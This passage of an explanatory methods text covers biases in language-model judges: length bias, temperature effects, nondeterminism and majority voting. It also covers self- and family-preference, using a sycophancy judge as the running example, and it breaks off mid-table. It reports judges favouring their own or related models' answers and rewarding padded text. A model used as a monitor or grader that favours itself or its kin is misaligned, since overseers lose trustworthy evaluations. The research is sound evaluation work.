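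Hu and colleagues compared both methods with human judgments. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions in three ways, and 25 people experienced with language models compared the answers with the references. The table shows how often each set of answers won against the usual references and against AdapAlpaca's length-matched references.

| Answers | People, usual references | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
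|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did, so the judge's low score for them was not simply a bias against short text. The length-controlled win rate was 24 points higher than the human win rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

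Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression, which is meant to predict the result at equal length. People's verdicts on the matched references are a better test of that prediction. Against those verdicts, the length-controlled figures are off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points instead of 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3. They are still less accurate than the judge's verdicts on matched references, which were within about one point of the human ones.

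The choice between raw and controlled win rates therefore depends on the question. A company checking whether users will like its model's concise answers needs the raw rate, while a researcher checking whether a new training method did more than make answers longer needs the controlled one. Reporting both shows how much the conclusion depends on length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports both on Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark with a similar regression built in. Length control lowered the score of a model trained with the paper's proposed method from 20.4 to 17.3, but the model still scored higher than those trained with two competing methods.

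### Padded and truncated pairs

Researchers can separate length from content by testing the judge on two kinds of answer pair. In a padded pair, the longer answer adds words but no substance, so the judge should declare a tie. In a truncated pair, the shorter answer is missing part of the content, so the judge should prefer the longer one.

A judge that always picks the longer answer would choose the complete answer in every truncated pair, so only the padded pairs would expose its bias. The truncated pairs are needed to catch a judge that shows no bias on padded pairs only because it calls everything a tie.

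Soumik built 50 padded pairs, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded answers averaging 64 words to an average of 178. He also built 25 truncated pairs by cutting complete answers from an average of 485 words to 182, always at the end of a sentence. Five judges compared the paired answers between April and June 2025. In the table, padding bias is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The last column gives results for the padded pairs when the judges were told to score five criteria and reason step by step, and saw each pair in both orders.

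| Judge | Padding bias, basic prompt | Complete answer chosen, basic prompt | Padding bias, detailed prompt and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.14 |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but with the basic prompt Llama and the two Gemini models also favoured answers that were merely longer. Soumik concludes that the direction of the bias varies between model families and that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers. The second conclusion is weak because Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts in 50, and it changed sign with the detailed prompt. That prompt lists completeness as a criterion, which may have encouraged judges to reward extra words.

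In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, but they don't test padding, because the longer text is the original and the rewrite may have lost content. The longer answer also came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36. But position can't explain the whole result, because Llama and both Gemini models still clearly preferred longer answers when shown every pair in both orders.

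The truncated pairs are an easy test, because each cut removed about 60% of the text. A judge that gets all 25 right might still miss the loss of one important sentence.

Researchers can also apply this idea to existing pairs by calculating accuracy separately for those in which the correct answer is longer and those in which it is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the difference:

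length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

This check would also reveal a preference for short answers that RewardBench, with its reversed length signal, rewards.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the accuracy of five reward models on school mathematics problems, both when the correct solution was verbose and when it was concise. An older model based on DeBERTa was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose but only 49.5% when it was concise, a length bias of +34 points. The four newer models were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. One of them, based on Llama, was right 56.2% of the time with verbose correct solutions and 81.2% with concise ones, a bias of −25 points.

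The study then tried to remove the length signal from the models. This narrowed the Llama-based model's gap from 25 points to about 6, mostly by raising its accuracy on verbose solutions. The DeBERTa model's gap also nearly disappeared, but its accuracy fell to about 46% on both kinds of pair, no better than guessing. A model with no length bias may therefore judge content well, or it may have little left to judge by once the length signal is removed.

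For the sycophancy judge, the more sycophantic reply needs to be longer in some of the opposite pairs and shorter in others. The researcher can make a reply more sycophantic by adding praise, which lengthens it, or by deleting a criticism, which shortens it. A judge that treats long replies as sycophantic would catch the added praise but miss the deleted criticism. A third set of honest replies padded with neutral text would show whether length alone can change the label.

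### Has length bias faded since 2023?

Two of the three models in Zheng and colleagues' test preferred nearly every padded list. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all of them. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but caution that they used a single prompt for pairwise comparison and that other rubrics or tasks could give different results.

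A correlation near zero is also ambiguous, because it combines any bias with any real relation between length and quality. If longer answers are better on average, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge penalizes length. The result is somewhat surprising, since surface features partly predict people's votes on MT-Bench and these judges agree with most of those votes. If length is one of the predictive features, it should correlate at least slightly with the judges' verdicts.

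Grades from newer judges can still correlate strongly with length on other tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising doctors. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement was up to three places.

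This link may be partly or wholly legitimate. The judges' instructions listed completeness as one of five criteria, and a longer medical answer may well cover more of what a doctor needs to know. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' assessments of the answers, so their data can't yet show how far doctors would share the judges' preference for longer answers.

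## What does temperature change, in the judge and in the model it grades?

Generation settings such as temperature can cause differences between two sets of responses, including differences in length, so the subject model's temperature can be a confounder. The judge's temperature affects whether it gives the same response the same grade every time.

Both temperatures work in the same way. A model gives every candidate token a score z and chooses among the tokens with

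probability ∝ exp(z / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the sycophancy judge is about to write its label and, at a temperature of 1, would choose "sycophantic" 90% of the time and "not sycophantic" 10% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it would choose "sycophantic" 75% of the time, and at 0.5 about 99% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%.

### How repeatable are a judge's verdicts?

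In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair at a temperature of 1 and ten times per pair at zero. The answers came from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o and were close in quality. A pair's flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

| Judge | Mean flip rate at 1 | Median at 1 | Pairs above 20% at 1 | Mean flip rate at 0 |
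|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 4.0% | 8 of 29 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 6.0% | 8 of 29 | 7.9% |

The medians are much lower than the means because a minority of pairs caused most of the flips. The two judges' average flip rate was 2.9% on 14 pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. Scores for single answers also varied, each with a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale, so an 8 for one answer and a 9 for another is weak evidence that the second is better.

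The comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit of temperature zero, because a flip rate tends to be lower with fewer runs. A judge that tossed a fair coin would have an average flip rate of about 44% over 50 runs but only 38% over ten. This effect is too small to explain the drop in the table.

Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature zero to the way OpenAI's servers process requests. Another possible cause is the random order of the answers in each run. A judge that always picked the first answer would contradict itself in about half of the runs, even with no randomness of its own. For GPT-4.1 mini, one pair still had a flip rate of 50% at zero. To separate the two causes, a researcher can repeat each comparison with the order fixed, then with the order swapped.

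Feng and colleagues provide evidence that lowering the temperature does little to reduce order effects. They ran two Qwen3 judges at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured how often swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts. On answers of similar quality, the rate stayed between 37.8% and 37.9% for the 4-billion-parameter judge and between 40.5% and 41.5% for the 30-billion-parameter judge.

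In a separate test, Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and estimated that a single verdict matches the judge's most common one at least 97% of the time. Each swap test uses two verdicts, so noise at that level could disturb at most about 6% of pairs. Most of the inconsistency therefore probably came from order rather than sampling. These figures measure only consistency, so they don't show whether temperature affected the judges' accuracy.

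### Why temperature zero hides uncertainty

Suppose the sycophancy judge would label one reply "sycophantic" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, and another 99% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it labels both "sycophantic" on every run, so the researcher can't tell that the judge is almost evenly split on the first reply at a temperature of 1.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how temperature affects a model's accuracy on true-or-false questions, and the same arithmetic applies to a judge with two labels. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the judge's chance of choosing the right label is spread evenly between one third and one across the responses. Its average accuracy is then 67%. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the likelier label, so it is right on the 75% of responses where that chance was above one half. It is wrong on the other 25%, and repeating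 the run produces the same errors.

Accuracy happens to rise in this example, but it would fall from 33% to 25% if the chances were spread between zero and two thirds. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. If the judge gives its label immediately, the researcher can read the probability of each label directly. If the judge reasons first, she can run it several times at its normal temperature and record how the verdicts split.

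### Why hosted models can still vary at zero

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a language model server handles several users' requests in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which token has the highest score if two are almost tied.

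Rounding makes the output vary only if the server adds numbers in a different order from run to run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work by Thinking Machines Lab, notes that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch. The user sees variation because the server processes the same request in a different batch each time. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling.

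*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. These were differences in wording, and many would not change a verdict. But when a judge reasons before it answers, one different word early on can lead to a different argument and sometimes a different label.

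*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences significantly affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. Verdicts that still change at temperature zero are therefore likely to be those where the judge assigned similar probabilities to the competing verdicts.

### Repeated grading removes noise but not bias

A common remedy for noise is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge is right on a response with probability p in each independent run, the majority of five runs is right with probability

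p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

This is 94% when p = 0.8 but 6% when p = 0.2, so voting makes the judge wrong more often in the second case.

A set of responses usually contains some that the judge tends to grade correctly and some that it tends to get wrong. Suppose the sycophancy judge's chance of grading a reply correctly is p = 0.8 for 80% of the replies and p = 0.2 for the rest, perhaps because it grades sympathy as flattery. A single run is right 68% of the time, and a majority vote of five runs is right about 77% of the time. More runs would bring this closer to 80% but never above it, because the majority vote would be wrong on nearly all the sympathetic replies.

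Yagubyan estimated how many runs of the judge are enough. On average, a majority of three runs matched the judge's 50-run majority 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 unstable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These numbers measure how quickly the verdict settles, but the settled verdict may be wrong.

Real judges can have biases much larger than their noise. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. The judges ranged from 30 points more generous than human graders (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points harsher (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Sampling at 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Yet lowering the temperature to zero changed the average score by no more than 9 points for any of the 11 judges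 tested.

Sunkavalli's figures imply a standard deviation of about 43 points between repeated scores of the same essay. Averaging nine runs would reduce this to about 14 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still be 189 points too harsh, because averaging doesn't remove bias. Using 100 human-scored essays to estimate and subtract each judge's average offset reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which a constant correction can't fix.

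*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) shows the same contrast between noise and systematic error in physics marking. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Temperature barely affected its average error, which stayed between 0.110 and 0.112 of the marks when it had a correct solution to consult. A false solution more than tripled the error, to between 0.358 and 0.369.

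*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 replies written to have a low, middle or high level of sycophancy. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at a temperature of zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the average scores had a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level at every temperature. This suggests that averages over several runs stay reliable at higher temperatures, although three widely spaced levels are easier to rank than real replies.

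Temperature can affect how well a judge agrees with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found little change in agreement for Llama and Gemini judges between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. But in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), a ChatGPT judge that gave only a score agreed with people much less at 0.3 than at 1. When it also had to explain or analyse, temperature made little difference in almost all cases. A researcher should therefore check her judge against human labels at the temperature she plans to use.

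Extra runs also use the same budget as extra responses. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging K runs per question multiplies the variance of the overall score by (1 + 2/K)/3, so four runs halve it. Doubling the number of questions also halves it, with half as many runs in total. Repetition cannot reduce the variance by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

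### How the subject model's temperature changes the responses

To measure how often the subject model flatters users, the researcher has to generate several replies to the same message and grade each of them. Running the judge five times on one reply gives no information about the other replies the model might have given. If the model flatters a user half of the time, five votes on one flattering reply give a confident label for that reply but don't show how often the model flatters.

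The temperature at which a model generates answers can affect their real quality. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from four models, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They checked the answers automatically, so no judge could bias the result. On nearly all questions, the chance of a correct answer either started at 100% at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0%, rose to a peak and then fell.

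A judge of correctness should therefore give different average grades at different temperatures. A difference in grades is a problem when it doesn't reflect a difference in the quality the judge is meant to measure. For example, a high temperature might make replies ramble, and a judge of flattery might wrongly grade the rambling as flattery.

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) measured how the answering model's temperature affects judges' preferences. Llama 3.1 8B answered 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity. GPT-4o ranked the answer generated at 1.5 last for 499 prompts, and Gemini did so for all 500. Three co-authors, who did not know the temperatures, ranked the answers to 150 of the prompts and also put the 1.5 answer last almost every time.

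At a temperature of 1.5, the text often became incoherent, and the judges had instructions to penalise incoherence. Their low rankings were therefore correct, but they would invalidate a comparison between a model running at 1.5 and another at 0.8.

The choice between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.8 was much closer. Based on the first-place counts, each judge preferred the answer generated at 0.8 for about 58% of prompts, excluding ties. A researcher might take a 58% win rate as evidence that one model is better than another, but here both answers came from the same model. The human raters had almost no preference between the two temperatures, but 150 prompts are too few to show that the raters differed from the judges.

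Parupudi and colleagues cut answers off at 300 tokens, and the average length was between 288 and 298 tokens at all three temperatures. Temperature might change answer length without that limit.

### Does a judge's agreement with people depend on the subject model's temperature?

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared judges' scores with human scores as the graded model's temperature changed. A version of GPT-2 answered 100 questions at low, medium and high temperatures. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two judges scored each answer three times. The table shows the correlation and the average difference in points between judge and human scores.

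| Subject temperature | Llama 3 8B, correlation | Qwen2.5 7B, correlation | Llama 3 8B, average error | Qwen2.5 7B, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.165 | 0.314 | 31.97 | 22.06 |
| Medium | 0.372 | 0.436 | 26.81 | 19.13 |
| High | 0.264 | 0.184 | 24.33 | 14.74 |

Both judges had their highest correlation at the medium setting, but with 100 answers per setting the differences are uncertain. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for Qwen's correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.58 at the medium setting and from −0.01 to 0.37 at the high setting. Tiwari treats these results as descriptive.

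Which setting looks best also depends on the measure. At the high setting, Qwen had its lowest correlation and its smallest average error. This could happen if most of the answers were bad and both the judge and the people scored them low. The error would then be small, but the scores would vary little, which tends to lower the correlation. A researcher who reported only one of the two measures could conclude that the high setting was either the best or the worst.

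Length explained little of the disagreement between judges and people. Adjusting for it across all 300 answers changed the correlation from 0.275 to 0.265 for Llama and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen. Because the adjustment pooled the three temperatures, it doesn't show whether length mattered more at one than at another. Noise in the judges can't explain the low correlations either, since Llama gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%.

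The main weakness is the subject model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested, has 671 billion. Half of GPT-2's answers were no longer than 77 characters. Current models write far longer and more coherent text, and temperature may affect them quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B is closer to current models, but it is also small and dates from 2024. No published study seems to have measured how a judge's error rates change with the temperature of a recent frontier model, so the size of this confounder in current studies is unknown.

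### Controlling the subject model's temperature

The basic control is to generate all the responses in a comparison at the same temperature, including those in the label sets that researchers use to test judges. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o expanded some of the correct answers at a temperature of 0.7 but wrote the flawed ones at 1.0. If the higher temperature left recognisable traces in the text, a judge could use them to pick the correct answer. The effect may be tiny, but using the same temperature for both would have ruled it out.

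Two models set to the same temperature can differ in how random their outputs are. Temperature rescales each model's probabilities, so the output of a model that strongly favours one token at every step will barely change between 0.3 and 0.8, while the output of a model with more evenly spread probabilities may change a lot. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole comparison at one or two other temperatures. If model A looks more sycophantic than model B at 0.3 but less so at 1, a result from either setting alone would be misleading.

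She also needs to check that the judge gives replies with the same content the same grade, whatever temperature they were generated at. The judge is given only the text, so temperature can affect its errors only through features of the replies. For a mathematics question, she can compare the grades of correct solutions generated at low and high temperature. For sycophancy, she can have people label replies from both temperatures without knowing which temperature produced each reply, then calculate the judge's true positive and true negative rates at each temperature.

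Suppose 10% of the subject model's replies are sycophantic at both a low and a high temperature, and the judge catches 80% of them at both. It wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies at the low temperature and 15% at the high one, because those replies ramble. The measured rate of sycophancy would rise from 12.5% to 21.5%, although the true rate is the same. Comparing the judge's true negative rates at the two settings would reveal the mistake, but running the judge at temperature zero or taking a majority of 50 runs would not.

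## Do judges favour their own answers and those of their own family?

A judge's error rates may also differ between subject models because one of them is the judge itself or a model from the same family. If a Gemini judge labels fewer of Gemini's replies sycophantic than GPT's, Gemini may really flatter users less, or the judge may be lenient towards Gemini's style. Zheng and colleagues suspected such a bias in 2023 but had too little data to confirm it.

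Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the best-known claim a year later, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that models could often tell their own summaries of news articles from other summaries, and that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. This suggested that a judge's ability to recognise its own text can affect its grades, which would be a problem for anyone who uses one model to train or monitor others.

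Early studies mostly measured how often a judge picked its own answers. This is a poor measure of bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons with a weaker model, and careful people would pick the same answers, the judge has made no mistake. To detect self-preference, researchers need to know how often the judge's answers were better.

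### Did the judge's own answer deserve to win?

Some tasks have answers that can be checked without a judge. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programs checked by automatic tests (MBPP+). The judges saw each pair in both orders.

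The more accurate models picked their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to do so. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. They call it legitimate self-preference when a model chooses its own correct answer, and harmful self-preference when it chooses its own wrong one. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

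These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, exactly one answer to each question is correct, and the judge wrote the correct one 95 times. If it always picked its own answer, its legitimate share would be 95%, even though it would never notice its own mistakes. A high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence that a model judges well, and the harmful rate is more informative.

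Open-ended questions have no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues (2025) used the combined votes of three other models instead: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call these votes gold judgments and define

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for the same answers

In one test on AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B and gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. On the same pairs, Llama gave Qwen 50.0% and the panel gave it 54.5%. Qwen's self-preference score was therefore −2.2 points, meaning that it rated its own answers slightly lower than the panel did. Without the panel's result, the difference between the two judges could suggest that either Qwen or Llama favoured itself.

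The self-preference score depends on how accurate the panel is. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. People gave the larger model a win rate of 63% and the panel gave it 66%, but the people and the panel agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs (a kappa of about 0.43). A self-preference score of two or three points could therefore come from the panel's errors as easily as from the judge's bias.

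### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so that a fair judge would have no reason to prefer its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Jinming Yang, Zheng Hu and colleagues, April 2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

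Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they gave the same judge pairs of equally good answers by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer twice − share in which it picks the target twice

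Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest positive bias, at 74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, at 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points.

Some of these judges were close to guessing even when one answer was much better than the other. Thirteen picked the better answer in at least 80% of such pairs, but even these were not all neutral. Six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

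The pairs may be less equal than intended, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Jinming Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 answers by quality, using answers chosen because they were hard to separate. The experts and the automatic method agreed on whether the two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs.

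The baseline is meant to remove a judge's general preferences for style and length. A more serious weakness is that it can't do this if either answer in a third-party pair is equally likely to be the target. The judge will then pick the target in about half of the pairs on which it gives a consistent verdict, whatever its preferences. A judge that likes bullet points and uses many of them itself will often choose its own answers over equally good ones, while its baseline stays at or below 50%. The difference will look like self-preference, although the judge would favour anyone's bullet points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could similarly mean that it prefers a style different from its own.

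### What if the judge can't answer the question?

Harmful self-preference can only appear on questions where the judge wrote the worse answer. These questions are often hard for the judge, so it may also have difficulty telling which answer is better. A judge that guessed at random would choose its own worse answer half the time without favouring itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They kept the question and the correct answer the same, but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer:

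excess = probability of choosing its own wrong answer over the correct one − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer over the same correct one

If several other models had also failed the question, the researchers averaged over their answers. For open-ended tasks, they used answers that a panel of models had ranked below the same reference answer. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the judge chose its own inferior answers more often than those of other models.

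On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%, 20 points higher than for other models' wrong answers (about 34.1%). The Qwen result is statistically significant but comes from only 20 questions. Llama 3.1 8B showed no self-preference, choosing its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time and other models' about 37.6% of the time.

Roytburg et al. applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery et al., Wei-Lin Chen et al. and Zhi-Yuan Chen et al. Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results remained statistically significant.

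The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions across judges and data sets. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own, and these partly offset the cases where a clear bias remained. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, so the main conclusion still holds.

The baseline also changes the apparent effect of model size. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues reported that larger judges showed less self-preference. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest scored 41.7 points for self-preference and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. But a judge that chose at random would score 42 points if the panel gave its answers a win rate of 8%. The next table shows Roytburg and colleagues' results for the same match-up, using only questions where the panel preferred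 Llama's answer.

| Qwen2.5 judge, parameters | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, and they treated other models' inferior answers just as they treated their own. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. A larger judge may still be the better choice for accuracy, but these results are no reason to expect it to be more neutral.

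### How well does the baseline match the wrong answers?

In the rerun of the news-summary experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 showed the opposite of self-preference. When their own summary was the worse one, they chose it about half of the time, but they chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

This result does not refute the original claim, because two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-5 also decided which summaries were inferior, so if it favoured its own family, only the worst GPT-4 summaries would have entered the comparison.

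Answers to mathematics problems are easier to match, since both are simply wrong, but one mistake can be more convincing than another. If a judge's own working leads it to the wrong result, 42, it will probably accept another response that ends in 42, whoever wrote it, and reject one that ends in 17. The excess would then measure how consistently the judge repeats a mistake rather than a preference for its own text. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain everything that remains.

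If the judge also favours other models from its own family, using one of them as the substitute would instead hide part of the judge's self-preference, because its support for the substitute is subtracted. Leaving out substitutes from the same provider changed the results very little.

The baseline also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict. When the baseline was applied, the benefit was inconsistent. On MATH500, reasoning lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers from 32.9% to 16.2%, but that model had shown no self-preference without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate rose from 35.7% to 45.9%, and its excess over the baseline rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The 35.7% figure rests on only 28 questions, so the size of the change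 is uncertain.

### How can researchers measure preference for a family?

A judge may also favour models that share its lineage. Awuni and colleagues tested for this in September 2026 with the same four open-weight judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, that often reversed their verdicts when the order changed. No judge graded text that it had written itself. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, which makes

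194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

An answer that won in both orders received a score of 1, and if the winner changed with the order, each answer received 0.5. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. Since the two scores in each comparison add up to 1, a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5.

The obvious way to look for family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620. Support across the four families sums to 2, so the other three must average (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460. On this measure, the Qwen judge appears strongly biased towards its own family, with a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge appears fair, since it gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004.

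But Qwen's answers were also popular with the other judges, who gave them 0.544 on average, while Yi's answers got only 0.421 from the judges outside their family. A better comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

Qwen: 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076

Yi: 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families by the same amount. The first comparison exaggerated Qwen's bias because Qwen's answers were strong, and hid Yi's bias because Yi's answers were weak.

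The algebra shows why. Write judge j's support for family c as

P(j, c) = ½ + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b(c) is how strong family c's answers are in the eyes of the whole panel, and γ(j, c) is the extra support that this particular judge gives them. The strengths are measured relative to the average, so they add up to zero over the four families. The extra support also adds up to zero, both over the families for each judge and over the judges for each family. For a family f, the two comparisons then work out as

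same judge, different families: 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

same family, different judges: 4/3 × γ(f, f)

The factor 4/3 appears because the other three values must average minus one third of the fourth. The table gives both comparisons for all four families, but only the second comparison excludes b(f). The third column and the "same judge" comparison rely on each judge's support adding up to 2.

| Family | Its judge's support for it | Its judge's average support for other families | Other judges' average support for it | Same judge, different families | Same family, different judges |
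|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

All four families received significantly more support from their own judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The last column comes from unrounded data, so the figure for Llama differs slightly from the result of subtracting the rounded figures.

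The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis in 72 ways, for instance with smaller judges or a different treatment of ties, and found lifts from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the main estimate to 3.7 points.

The same idea works for a judge that labels one reply at a time, with an extra step. In pairwise comparison, a judge can't be generous to everyone, but a sycophancy judge can be strict or lenient with every model it grades. Suppose a Gemini judge and a GPT judge label replies from both families:

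| Judge | Gemini replies labelled sycophantic | GPT replies labelled sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
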